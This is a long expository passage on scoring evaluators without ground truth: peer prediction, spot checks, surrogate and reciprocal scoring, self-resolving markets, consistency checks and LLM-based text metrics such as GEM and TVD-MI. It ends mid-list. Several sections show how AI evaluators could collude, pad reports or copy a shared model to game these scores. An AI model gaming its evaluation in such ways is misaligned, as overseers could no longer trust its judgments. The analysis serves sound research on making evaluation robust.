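In a paper subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", Gao and colleagues proved that constant pay never needs more checks than any of the universal mechanisms they examined, under mild conditions on the surface signal and the scoring rule. This is because peer prediction rewards evaluators for doing what the others do, so the checks have to outweigh the reward for coordinating on polish, while with constant pay they only have to outweigh the effort of reading. The paper also reports that Wright and colleagues had successfully used spot checks with constant pay to grade a large class for three years.

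However, the comparison holds peer prediction to a demanding standard. It requires honesty to pay more than every other equilibrium, which assumes that evaluators will find and adopt whichever one pays best. If the organiser can instead start with honest peers and keep them honest, the multi-question rule makes reading worthwhile without any checks, whereas constant pay without checks gives nobody a reason to read. A developer can meet this condition by training one evaluator against honest peers that are no longer being updated.

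De Alfaro, Polychronopoulos and Shavlovsky (2015), whose work Gao and colleagues describe, arrange students in a tree. They use trusted reports to reward the top layer and peer prediction to reward each lower layer. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, so does the layer below it, and so on down, which makes honesty the only equilibrium. The organiser needs trusted reports only for the few students at the top, but every student has to know which layer they are in. An AI developer could imitate the tree by training evaluators in generations and scoring each generation against the one before, but any surface signal the first generation picked up would pass to all the others.

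The 2020 paper also mentions newer work in which the chance of a check depends on the reports. For example, an organiser could check more often when the evaluators agree suspiciously well.

### Paying for what a quick look misses

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, replied with a design that needs no trusted reports. Most people asked which American state is closest to Africa guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert knows both the answer and the common guess, and has a reason to report the guess if she expects to be scored against the crowd. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that evaluators with more expertise, or who make more effort, know what those with less would report. Signals then form a hierarchy, in which anyone who obtains a higher-level signal also obtains the lower ones.

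Their mechanism asks evaluators for their own judgment and, optionally, for what a less careful reader would conclude. It pays separately for each level of care. The payment for a level is the mutual information between everything the evaluator reported and a peer's signal at that level, conditional on the peer's signals at lower levels. This measures how much the evaluator's report reveals about the peer's signal to someone who already knows what a quick look would have revealed.

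In one example, ten graders assess the same essay. All of them can see its length, and each judges writing correctly 90% of the time and quality correctly 70% of the time. Writing and quality are both good or both bad in 80% of essays. A grader who looks only at length and writing shares 0.919 nats of information with a peer who reports all three signals. A grader who also judges quality shares 0.931 nats, about 1% more, so scoring by plain mutual information gives graders almost no reason to judge quality. Conditional on length and writing, however, the first grader shares 0.0041 nats with the peer's quality signal and the second shares 0.0115, nearly three times as much.

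The organiser still has to multiply these small numbers by weights large enough to make up for the effort, so it needs to know how much effort each judgement takes. In the example, two graders need 5 units of effort to judge quality and 2 to judge only the writing, while the other eight need 10 and 4. The cheapest weights that work are close to zero for length, 0.56 for writing and 424 for quality. The two efficient graders then earn 5 for judging quality, which just makes up for their effort, while the other eight do better by doing nothing. At least two graders have to find the deepest level worthwhile, because otherwise there is no second quality report to compare with the first.

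With language models, the organiser could at least measure effort as computation. The weight of 424 is more worrying because it also multiplies any error in estimating the mutual information. At that weight, the 0.025 nats that two coin-tossing evaluators appear to share over 20 questions would be worth 10.6 points, twice what an honest grader earns. Kong and Schoenebeck have a version for small numbers of questions that avoids this by counting agreements, much as Dasgupta and Ghosh do, but it requires everyone to know the hierarchy in advance. Another version infers the hierarchy from the reports by grouping similar lists of answers, but their analysis of it assumes infinitely many questions.

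A third version handles a single question. Evaluators forecast what their peers will report at each level, and a proper scoring rule rewards accurate forecasts. Those who took only a quick look can't forecast careful judgments well, so they score lower. Like the Bayesian truth serum, this version requires evaluators to share a common prior.

### Naming the surface signal

Part of the design works without the full hierarchy. An organiser who knows which surface signal to worry about can subtract what that signal already predicts. In the version that counts agreements, the organiser does this by grouping the towns by polish, just as grouping them by wealth dealt with rich and poor towns. Evaluators that report polish then score 0, while honest ones still score 0.18. If the score is conditional mutual information instead, reporting polish also scores 0 and honest judgment still scores 0.066.

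The organiser doesn't have to label the surface signals itself. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest getting a quick impression from evaluators who have only 15 seconds per item, or from a machine-learning system, and conditioning on that. Later experiments with language models similarly condition on a paper's abstract. Kong and Schoenebeck also suggest treating race, sex and other stereotypes as surface signals, so that evaluators would earn nothing for sharing a prejudice.

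Conditioning on a surface signal has a drawback when the signal is a fair guide to the outcome. An evaluator gets no credit for the part of its judgment that a quick look would have predicted, even if that part is correct. Evaluators can also still coordinate on other features, such as the length of the town's name, if the organiser conditions only on polish. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge this weakness and give the example of evaluators who collude to report the third letter of the third word. The organiser cannot condition on every feature, since ten yes-or-no features would divide 200 towns into 1,024 groups.

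For some features, an organiser of AI evaluators can also stop them from sharing the signal. It could prepare a polished and a rough version of each final report, with the same content, and give each evaluator one version at random. Two evaluators that report polish would then agree about the same town only half the time and earn 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, and the organiser would not need to sort the towns into groups. But rewriting a report may remove real evidence along with the polish, and the organiser still has to think of the feature first.

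### Checking an outcome that nobody measures

The trusted report in Gao and colleagues' model of spot checks is another evaluator's reading, so the true outcome isn't needed. That reading may be wrong, as long as it is unbiased and agrees with careful judgments more than with surface signals. For the school reform, it could come from historians who spend months on each of 20 towns chosen at random from 200. Kong and Schoenebeck consider spot checks expensive, and impossible where opinions are very subjective, as with essays or restaurants.

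The organiser would have to trust that the historians are unbiased, because there is no outcome to compare them with. Suppose presentation influences them too, and on a fraction *g* of the towns they judge only by the polish of the final report. An honest evaluator then expects 0.18(1 − *g*) from a check, and one that reports polish expects 0.50*g*. Once *g* exceeds about 0.26, the checks reward reporting polish more than honesty, and adding more checks would make the problem worse.

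Checks on something measurable, such as election turnout or the number of contested council seats, would avoid relying on historians. But they would reward evaluators for judging things that nobody doubted could be scored.

Even good historians limit what the panel can contribute. An AI evaluator might read every page of an archive that the historians only sampled and find that the reform failed for a reason they missed, but the check would count its report as a disagreement. An evaluator that can predict the historians' conclusion would score higher by reporting that conclusion instead, for the same reason that a player who recognises a woodcock types "bird".

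## Scoring forecasts that resolve late or never, 2020–2026

If an organiser knew how often the historians in a spot check are wrong, they could correct evaluators' scores for those mistakes, at least on average. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) derives this correction and applies it to ordinary peers, whose error rates nobody knows in advance.

### Correcting the score for a peer's mistakes

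The evaluators in this method report probabilities. Let *q* be the probability an evaluator gives to "better", and let *S(q, 1)* and *S(q, 0)* be the scores that a proper rule would give it if the reform worked and if it failed. A peer's yes-or-no report stands in for the outcome. The peer has two error rates: *e₁* is the chance that it says "not better" where the reform worked, and *e₀* is the chance that it says "better" where the reform failed. If the peer says "better", the evaluator receives

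[(1 − *e₀*) *S(q, 1)* − *e₁* *S(q, 0)*] / (1 − *e₁* − *e₀*),

and if the peer says "not better", it receives

[(1 − *e₁*) *S(q, 0)* − *e₀* *S(q, 1)*] / (1 − *e₁* − *e₀*).

Suppose an evaluator states 0.8 and both error rates are 0.2. Under the quadratic rule 1 − (*q* − outcome)², the truth would earn it 0.96 if the reform worked and 0.36 if it failed. The corrected scores are (0.8 × 0.96 − 0.2 × 0.36)/0.6 = 1.16 when the peer says "better" and (0.8 × 0.36 − 0.2 × 0.96)/0.6 = 0.16 when it says "not better". Where the reform worked, the peer says "better" 80% of the time, so the evaluator averages

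0.8 × 1.16 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.96.

Where the reform failed, the average score is 0.2 × 1.16 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.36, exactly the score that the true outcome would have produced.

The correction raises the evaluator's best answer from 0.68, the probability that its peer says "better", to 0.8. But it also makes the scores noisier, so the organiser would need more questions to rank the evaluators. The gap between the two possible scores grows from 0.6 to 1.0, and it would be 3.0 if peers were wrong 40% of the time.

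To estimate the error rates, the organiser counts how often one peer says "better", how often two peers both say it about the same town, and how often three do. If the reform worked in a share *p* of the towns and the peers err independently, these frequencies are

*p*(1 − *e₁*) + (1 − *p*)*e₀*,

*p*(1 − *e₁*)² + (1 − *p*)*e₀*², and

*p*(1 − *e₁*)³ + (1 − *p*)*e₀*³.

That gives three equations for three unknowns. If the reform worked in 70% of towns and peers are wrong 20% of the time, the frequencies are 0.62, 0.46 and 0.36. These fit both the correct solution and one with the labels swapped, in which the reform worked in only 30% of towns and peers are wrong 80% of the time. To choose between them, the organiser has to know whether the reform worked in more than half of the towns. If it worked in exactly half, as in most of the examples so far, this information doesn't help and the method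 fails.

The peers don't have to be honest, as long as their reports carry some information and each peer follows the same strategy for every town. Liu and colleagues proved that with enough evaluators and questions, honesty is then the best strategy whatever the peers do. But the peers' errors must be independent. Suppose all the peers copy one newspaper that is right about 80% of towns. Two or three peers then all say "better" as often as one does, so all three frequencies are 0.62, and the equations give error rates of zero. The organiser would conclude that the newspaper is never wrong and score everyone against it without correcting for its errors.

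Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of forecasts and quiz answers for which the truth was known. In nine of them, evaluators' surrogate scores correlated above 0.8 with their true scores under the quadratic and logarithmic rules. The next best method, which uses an adjusted average of the crowd's forecasts as the outcome, reached that level in at most six sets, and Kong's determinant in at most two. Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair to methods designed for other purposes. Surrogate scores also made poor forecasters look somewhat better than they were. In the seven sets about world events, the majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions, so agreeing with peers was already a good sign of accuracy. None of the forecasters were paid by the method, so the test covers ranking but not incentives.

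### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Surrogate scoring needs many similar questions, which aren't available for some topics, such as a new constitution. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a method that works on a single question. The organiser recruits two groups of forecasters with strong track records, keeps them apart, and pays each forecaster according to how closely their forecast matches the other group's median.

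A common way to forecast a policy's effects is to ask, for example, how many people will die in a pandemic if the government mandates masks, and how many if it doesn't. But governments are more likely to mandate masks when a pandemic is severe, so someone who believes masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can observe both futures, so proper scoring rules can't score these forecasts directly.

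Their first study used questions that did resolve. In June 2021, they asked 1,479 people on Prolific, a website that recruits survey participants, to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. They kept 1,284 of the participants, randomly assigned to three groups. In the first, $100 prizes went to the five people whose forecasts came closest to the truth. In the second, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in an earlier tournament funded by the US intelligence community. In the control group, five people chosen at random won the prizes. The table shows median errors on a standardised scale.

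| Group | People | Error of the central forecast | Error across the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prize | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for matching the truth | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, rewarding people for predicting the superforecasters' forecasts worked as well as rewarding them for predicting the truth. It worked slightly less well (p = 0.03) on the second measure, which also counts how well people judged the range of possible results. Both groups did better than the control group.

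However, the superforecasters in this study were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the participants were predicting a panel that had an incentive to be accurate. The study therefore supports scoring evaluators against a good panel, but it doesn't show that two panels scored only against each other would stay accurate.

The second study did score two panels against each other. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks forecasting US Covid deaths, first under existing policies and then under 11 additional policies and two combinations of them. The teams couldn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The teams' combined forecasts implied that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together save over 40,000 lives, and that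 a $20 billion prize for a vaccine would save the fewest that year.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### Guessing respectable opinion

The obvious objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards forecasters for guessing what respectable people will say. In the school example, suppose there are two large panels whose members work alone, and an evaluator that saw "better" believes the reform worked with probability 0.8. If everyone on the other panel is honest, that panel's median will be 0.8 if the reform worked and 0.2 if it failed. The evaluator's best forecast of the median is therefore 0.68, the same as its chance of agreeing with a single honest peer. But members of the other panel can make the same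 calculation. If they state 0.68 or 0.32, depending on what they saw, the evaluator's best forecast of their median falls to 0.61. As this reasoning is repeated, the forecasts converge on what everyone knew at the start, as in Waggoner and Chen's analysis. Here that is a probability of 0.5, whatever the archive contains.

Karger and colleagues reply that good forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake. In their model, a forecaster loses utility for missing the truth as well as for missing the others' average, and the best report is a weighted average of the two. They conclude that forecasters will report honestly, but they assume that nobody starts with a shared expectation that reports could drift towards. The school panel does have such an expectation, and an evaluator there that gives equal weight to the truth and the prize would state 0.71. Valuing the truth keeps its report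 from drifting all the way to 0.5, but some drift remains. Training a language model on the reciprocal score alone would reward it only for matching the others' average.

They also show how a lazy equilibrium could arise. Three forecasters have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero, say 100 million after a quick search, or do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. If they win a prize only when all three agree, agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium. But if one forecaster, Anna, always does the modelling and the other two know it, they can win only by doing it too.

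This argument depends on a prize that requires unanimity. In the version Karger and colleagues used, forecasters aim for the other team's median, and one careful forecaster won't move that median if everyone else gives the quick answer. Moving it takes a majority of careful forecasters, which is presumably why the researchers insist on recruiting people with strong track records. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 commentary on the method, describes how, without such a majority, good forecasters correctly expect a poor answer from the rest and everyone converges on it.

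Forecasters may also ignore evidence they think the other team has missed, such as an article in an uncommon language. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Fifty copies of one language model would be much more likely to all miss it, because they tend to search in the same places. If each copy has a 10% chance of finding the article, but either all of them find it or none do, the chance of missing it is still 90%.

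Karger and colleagues suggest having outside judges grade forecasters' written reasoning to counter laziness. To counter collusion between friends on opposite teams, they suggest keeping membership anonymous and adding more teams. These measures make cheating harder but don't change what the score rewards.

### When both panels are wrong

If two panels each have an 80% chance of being right about a reform and err independently, their agreement raises that probability to about 94%. The probability stays at 80% if they share every mistake, like the two evaluators that copied the same newspaper archive.

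The Covid teams' pooled median forecast was 280,000 US deaths in 2020, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Their ranking of policies could still be right, since it depends on differences between forecasts. But the similarity of the two rankings doesn't show that it is, because forecasters who had read the same epidemiological models could have made the same mistakes.

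Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research. Several studies agreed that contact tracing or limits on large gatherings were among the less effective measures. But the teams had ranked the stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, and several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues think the mismatch may be because their hypothetical order was stricter than most real ones. Astral Codex Ten points out that even a perfect match with published research might mean only that the forecasters had found the most prominent paper and repeated its results.

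Evaluators can also agree on the wrong answer without sharing any source. Chen and colleagues note that the beliefs of infinitely many people with independent signals can be insufficient to identify the truth. Suppose 90% of school reforms succeed and this one failed. Most evaluators see "not better", but still give "better" a probability of 0.69. The rest see "better" and give it 0.97. Every evaluator on both panels honestly but wrongly thinks the reform probably worked.

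The organiser can learn more from agreement between panels by choosing panels likely to make different mistakes. Karger and colleagues describe a proposal by Scoblic and others, who identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. For the school reform, an organiser could use panels that disagree about what good self-government is. But if the panels meant different things by "better", their disagreement wouldn't show that any of them had misread the evidence.

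*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about threats to humanity's survival, and for judging how useful forecasters' questions and explanations are. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, then used the method for far-future questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included subject experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Karger has said that both groups might be wrong, but that their probabilities are a starting point for debate. This use of the forecasts is modest and defensible, and it doesn't require treating the score as a measure of accuracy.

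### A market that closes at random

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) scores each evaluator against one that has seen more evidence, whereas in reciprocal scoring neither panel knows more than the other. Evaluators arrive one at a time, read all the earlier forecasts and state their own probability. After each forecast, a random draw determines whether the market closes, so no participant decides when it ends. The final forecast then serves as the outcome.

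Each evaluator is rewarded for improving on the forecast before it. If the previous forecast was *q′*, the evaluator states *q* and the final forecast is *r*, the evaluator receives

*r* ln(*q*/*q′*) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q′*)].

Suppose the first evaluator on the school panel moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8. It earns 0.40 if the market ends at 0.95 and loses 0.85 if it ends at 0.05. The final evaluator will know the first one's conclusion and have additional information. An honest first evaluator can't predict whether later evidence will raise or lower the forecast, so it expects the final forecast to average 0.8. Its expected reward is then 0.19, the same as if the truth would be revealed.

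An evaluator near the end could try to exploit this by exaggerating, because the final evaluator would take its report seriously. The last few evaluators therefore get a flat fee instead of a score, so that everyone who is scored has enough evaluators after it to dilute its influence on the final forecast. For the school panel, the formula of Srinivasan and colleagues requires six evaluators on a flat fee, and finer gradations of evidence would require more. An organiser who wants to score 20 evaluators on average would close the market with probability 1/26 after each forecast.

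Truthful reporting is an equilibrium under five assumptions:

- Evaluators are rational and care only about their average reward, and everyone knows this.
- They share a common prior.
- Different signals lead to different probabilities, so later evaluators can infer what earlier ones saw.
- Signals are independent given the truth.
- Every evaluator has at least some minimum amount of information, and no signal comes close to settling the question.

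According to Srinivasan and colleagues, only the last of these assumptions goes beyond what theorists usually assume about ordinary prediction markets. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, everyone earns zero, which is less than they would expect to earn by reporting honestly. The method needs only one question, so it suits a new constitution better than the multi-question rules do.

Evaluators can still collude. Each is scored on how it changes the forecast, so their scores can't total more than ln 2, or 0.69, when the market starts at 0.5. If the first evaluator moves the forecast to 0.99 and the others repeat it, they score a total of 0.64 without reading anything. An honest panel can score only slightly higher, so a single operator who controls all the evaluators would have little reason to pay for the reading.

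The independence assumption is equally important. Suppose every evaluator relies on the same mistaken newspaper article but treats the others' conclusions as separate evidence. The first moves the forecast to 0.8, the second to 0.94 and the third to 0.98. By the sixth it is above 0.999, and everyone who contributed to the mistake scores well. An organiser could put trusted evaluators last, which Srinivasan and colleagues show would also support honesty, but the result would then depend on those evaluators' judgment, as spot checks do.

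Srinivasan and colleagues have no experimental results and call experiments the most important next step. Lehmann considers "market" a misnomer, since the method is peer prediction in sequence. He is also sceptical of ordinary markets that resolve to their own final price, arguing that such a market is a bubble because nothing external determines its value. He describes a market that researchers set up to predict whether scientific studies would replicate. When the replications took too long, the researchers paid participants based on the final prices, and the market's predictions later proved correct for 75% of the studies. Lehmann doesn't count this as evidence for self-resolving markets, because the participants thought when they traded that real results would decide their payments.

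A chain of prediction markets may keep the scoring of late-resolving questions tied to the truth. Astral Codex Ten discusses a reader's suggestion for forecasting whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. A market today would pay according to the price of another market five years from now, which would pay according to a third, and so on until the last market pays according to the actual result. Nobody would have to wait 80 years for their money. The school reform has no such result for a last market to use.

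### Checking whether a model's forecasts fit together

Most recent work on language models as forecasters relies on questions that resolve within months. Researchers now use models to write such questions in large numbers, and train other models on the answers. Some researchers evaluate forecasts before the answers are known by checking whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

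If a model gives "the reform left the town better governed" a probability of 0.70 and the opposite claim 0.45, the two add up to 1.15, so at least one must be wrong. A trader who sold $1 bets on both claims at those prices would collect $1.15, pay out $1 whichever was true, and keep 15 cents. A model also shouldn't give a higher probability to both turnout and budgeting having improved than to turnout having improved, or to a law being repealed by 2040 than to it being repealed by 2050.

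Paleka and colleagues (2025) built a set of consistency checks for language models, and measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make by betting against a model's contradictory forecasts. On questions that later resolved, models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate. In separate work, researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on short-term questions with known answers, and its long-range forecasts became more consistent.

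Consistency checks avoid several problems with peer prediction. They need no peers, no common prior and no collection of similar towns, and evaluators can't pass them by colluding. They can also be applied to the school reform today. But they can only reveal errors, and can't confirm that a forecast is accurate. An evaluator that gives "better" a probability of 0.9 and "not better" 0.1 is consistent, as is one that reverses the two numbers. A model that relies entirely on an inaccurate newspaper can pass every check, and so can one that assigns 0.5 to both outcomes without opening the archive.

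The link between consistency and accuracy might also weaken if developers trained models on the checks. A model could learn to pick one number arbitrarily and calculate the rest from it. Developers would notice if consistency improved without accuracy on questions that resolve, but they would have no way to tell for the school reform.

Apparently no published study has tested whether any of these methods makes AI evaluators more accurate about societal outcomes that will never resolve. The Covid policy study comes closest, but its forecasters were human, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that such forecasts can rarely be checked directly. An organiser could test a method on questions whose answers are known but hidden from the evaluators, as Liu and colleagues did. Whether the results would carry over to the school reform depends on whether evaluators make the same kinds of mistakes when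 no answer exists.

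## Language models as scorers of written judgments, 2024–2026

Every mechanism described so far needs reports that the organiser can tabulate, such as "better", "not better" or a probability. An evaluator that has read a whole archive could write pages about what it found. But no two evaluators would write the same page, so the organiser can't count how often each pair of reports occurs together. Language models can get around this because they can assign a probability to any passage, including one that nobody has written before.

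### How much one text helps to predict another

Suppose evaluators A and B each write a page about the same town. The organiser asks a language model how probable B's page is after reading A's, and how probable it is without A's. The score for A is

ln *P*(B's text | A's text) − ln *P*(B's text).

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The log probability of a page is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Say B writes that the council moved its meetings to the evening. Without A's page, the model might give that sentence a probability of one in a million. If A mentions the same change, the probability might rise to one in a thousand, which adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to A's score. A sentence in B's page that A's page doesn't help predict adds roughly nothing, and one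 that A's page makes less likely lowers the score.

Mutual information is the average of ln [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))] over pairs of reports. That expression equals this score because *P*(*x*, *y*)/*P*(*x*) is the probability of *y* given *x*. Each town supplies one draw, and the average score over many towns approaches the mutual information. On the two-answer panel, a match scores ln(0.68/0.5), or +0.31, and a mismatch scores ln(0.32/0.5), or −0.45. With 68% matches, the average is the 0.066 nats found earlier.

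This works only if the language model's probabilities are right. The average comes out too low if the model is bad at predicting B's page from A's, and too high if it is bad at predicting B's page on its own. In the second case, almost any related text would improve the prediction. Even a page about a different town might raise the score by showing the model how such reports are written.

### Reviews of papers and restaurants

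Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) revived the original peer-prediction method in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*. They replaced its known prior with a language model that turns each report into a forecast of a peer's report. They point out that this approach handles text more easily than simpler answers, which give the model little information on which to base a forecast.

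Their mechanism bases A's payment only on the first term of the score, since A can't affect the second. They proved that if the model's forecasts are close to the true probabilities, and B reads carefully and reports honestly, A can gain little by lying or by reading less. The possible gain grows with the size of the payments. If careful reading adds only 0.01 nats over skimming and takes extra effort worth one point, the organiser has to multiply the scores by 100 to make up for that effort. A forecasting error of 0.05 nats could then be worth five points to a dishonest evaluator.

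They tested the mechanism on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference, and on 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. They chose the 2020 conference because few reviewers could have used a language model then. Before scoring, another model rewrote each review in a standard style so that reviewers wouldn't earn points for sounding alike. A second version, for models that don't provide token probabilities, splits the peer's review into separate judgments and has GPT-4 rate, from −3 to 3, how strongly the candidate's review supports or contradicts each one.

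Scores fell significantly when the researchers replaced a review with one of a different paper or restaurant, deleted every other sentence, or deleted every other judgment. They also fell when a GPT-4 review replaced the human one, and fell further with GPT-3.5. These drops show that the score responds to large losses of content, but nobody was paid according to the score, so the results don't show that such payment would lead people to write better reviews.

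In a variant, the model also receives the paper's abstract before making its forecast, so a reviewer who only restates the abstract adds nothing to the forecast. This variant penalised the model-written reviews more heavily.

### GEM and GRE-bench

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) adapts the payment into a measurement called GEM. GEM restores the second term, so it measures how much a review adds rather than how predictable its peer was. A variant, GEM-S, conditions both terms on a synopsis, such as the abstract.

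The first experiment compared GEM's scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 reviews that students had written of each other's machine-learning projects. The rank correlation was 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S, but 0.30 without the rewriting step. GPT-4o, asked directly to judge the reviews, reached 0.54. The second experiment altered human reviews of 300 ICLR 2023 papers and measured the change in average score, in standard deviations.

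| Change to the review | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −0.40 | −0.41 | −1.29 |
| Same, with GPT-4o filling the gaps | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Replaced by a review based only on the abstract | −0.19 | −0.57 | +0.72 |
| Reworded by GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Reworded by Llama 3.1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Meaningless sentences added | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.11 |

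The judge was better at detecting deleted sentences. But it rated a review by a model given only the abstract above one by a person who had presumably read the paper. It also gave higher scores for padding.

GRE-bench ranks language models by having them review ICLR papers and scoring their reviews against human reviews. Larger models mostly scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, and the ranking was nearly the same whether a model with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters did the scoring (a rank correlation of 0.93). New papers arrive each year, so developers can't easily train on the answers.

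Several large models scored above the human average, including on the version that conditions on the abstract. That complicates the earlier finding that human reviews outscored GPT-4's. Xu and colleagues suspected that the models were repeating strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had already stated, which human reviewers often leave out. When they also conditioned on a summary of those statements, the human reviewers scored above the models. The ranking of humans and models therefore depended on what the organiser chose to condition on. For the school reform, an organiser would also have to choose how much of the final report to condition on, without knowing which ranking is right.

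### Crowd workers who ask a chatbot

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that GEM needs references with original human content. If GPT-4o wrote all the reference reviews, it might get the highest score because its own reviews resemble them.

Simple labels have the same problem. Suppose the organiser hires people to answer "better" or "not better" for each town, and some of them paste the material into a chatbot and copy its answer. The honest workers are right 80% of the time and the chatbot 70%, with independent errors. Two copiers always agree, so each earns 0.50 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Two honest workers earn 0.18 each, and an honest worker paired with a copier earns 0.12. Once about 14% of the workers copy, copying earns more than reading the material.

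Labels have no writing style that could reveal copying, so the organiser can instead ask the chatbot to label the towns and treat its answers as a surface signal. The organiser then compares workers only on towns to which the chatbot gave the same answer. Within each group, a copier always gives the same answer and earns zero, while two honest workers still earn about 0.15.

The repair depends on the organiser using the same model as the copiers. If the copiers all use a second model, which disagrees with the organiser's on a random 10% of towns, then within each group two copiers still always give the same answer for the same town, but their answers for different towns match only 82% of the time. They therefore score 0.18 and beat the honest workers again. To prevent this, the organiser would have to condition on every model that workers might use, which would leave fewer towns in each group.

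Conditioning on a language model's answers is a way to find out which labels came from people. When the evaluators are themselves language models, the organiser can't discard everything a model would say. Conditioning on one model's answers would reward the others only for what those answers leave out, including any mistakes the others share with each other but not with that model.

### Asking whether two texts share a source

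Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replaced token probabilities with a question that any chatbot can answer. They show a language model two texts and ask whether they come from the same source. The true-positive rate is the share of same-source pairs that it recognises as such, and the true-negative rate is the share of different-source pairs that it correctly rejects. The score, which they call TVD-MI, is

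true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1.

If the model recognises 85% of the pairs about the same town and rejects 80% of the pairs about different towns, the score is 0.65. A model that guesses gets zero on average.

The idea is close to Dasgupta and Ghosh's. On the two-answer panel, suppose the model labels two answers "same source" whenever they match. It correctly labels 68% of the pairs from the same town and 50% of the pairs from different towns, which gives 0.68 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.18, the same score as their rule gives.

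TVD stands for total variation distance, which measures how much the actual pairs of reports differ from pairs matched at random. Like ordinary mutual information, it can't rise when an evaluator merely alters its own signal, but only TVD is capped at 1, however much two texts have in common. The model's score is a lower bound on the true value, because a model that judged sources better could only increase it.

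### A ceiling on what a sample can prove

Robertson and Koyejo extended a theorem about how much shared information anyone can confidently claim from a limited sample. Suppose an organiser has 100 pairs of reports and no text occurs twice. An organiser who knows nothing about how evaluators write can't tell whether they draw on an endless variety of texts or on a pool of 200,000, since 100 draws from such a pool would rarely include a repeat. Two reports from that pool can share at most ln 200,000, or 12.2 nats, so the organiser can't safely claim more than that, even if the reports share hundreds. Raising that ceiling by one nat takes about 65% more pairs, so the number of pairs needed grows exponentially with the amount of information claimed.

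With total variation, the organiser could in principle use the same 100 pairs to certify values up to 0.999995, out of a possible 1. One strange pair of texts also can't dominate the average.

The theorem is a good reason to prefer bounded measures, but its implications for language models are limited. It covers methods that consider only which texts repeat, whereas a language model also uses the content of the texts. The theorem also concerns what an organiser can prove in the worst case, and does not show that a score will withstand a particular attack.

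### The same model as judge and as detector

To test the score, Robertson and Koyejo had GPT-4o-mini translate, summarise and review texts in ten domains, following about 30 different instructions in each. Some instructions were to do the task faithfully, and others were to change the style, distort the content or make little effort. They then used GPT-4o-mini both to detect shared sources and to judge quality in the conventional way.

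The area under the curve (AUC) measures how often a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair containing one distorted or lazy text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TVD-MI reached 0.70 to 0.77 on translation and summarisation, and beat the judge in nine of the ten domains. On peer review, the task most like judging a school reform, its AUC was only 0.54.

The researchers next attacked the scores with superficial changes to the texts. They flipped the case of every fifth letter, added formatting tags, padded the texts with rows of X's, or inserted short codes at regular intervals.

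| AUC on summaries of Reddit stories | No attack | Range over the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TVD-MI | 0.77 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Log-probability score | 0.69 | 0.55–0.62 |
| Judge shown the original story | 0.66 | 0.54–0.67 |

A judge that didn't see the story scored about 0.5. The paper's abstract gives TVD-MI's range under attack as 0.70–0.77, but the detailed results cover only this dataset. Robertson and Koyejo disclose that they added the AUC analysis after registering their plan. The result still deserves some weight because the detector and the judge were the same model and only the question differed.

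No evaluator designed these attacks to raise its own score. Robertson and Koyejo warn that an evaluator could add "shared but unhelpful overlap", for example by including as many details from the source as possible. As with polish, the data processing inequality does not protect against this. On the school panel, an evaluator could list every councillor's name and every meeting date. If its peers did the same, the texts would match closely but contain nothing about whether the reform worked.

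### Comparing the metrics

Each of these papers had used its own tests. Xu, Lu and colleagues compared the methods on the same tests in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (August 2026). The group includes the inventors of GEM, so it was partly checking its own work.

The paper breaks each metric into four choices:

- which measure of shared information to use (the logarithmic one or total variation);
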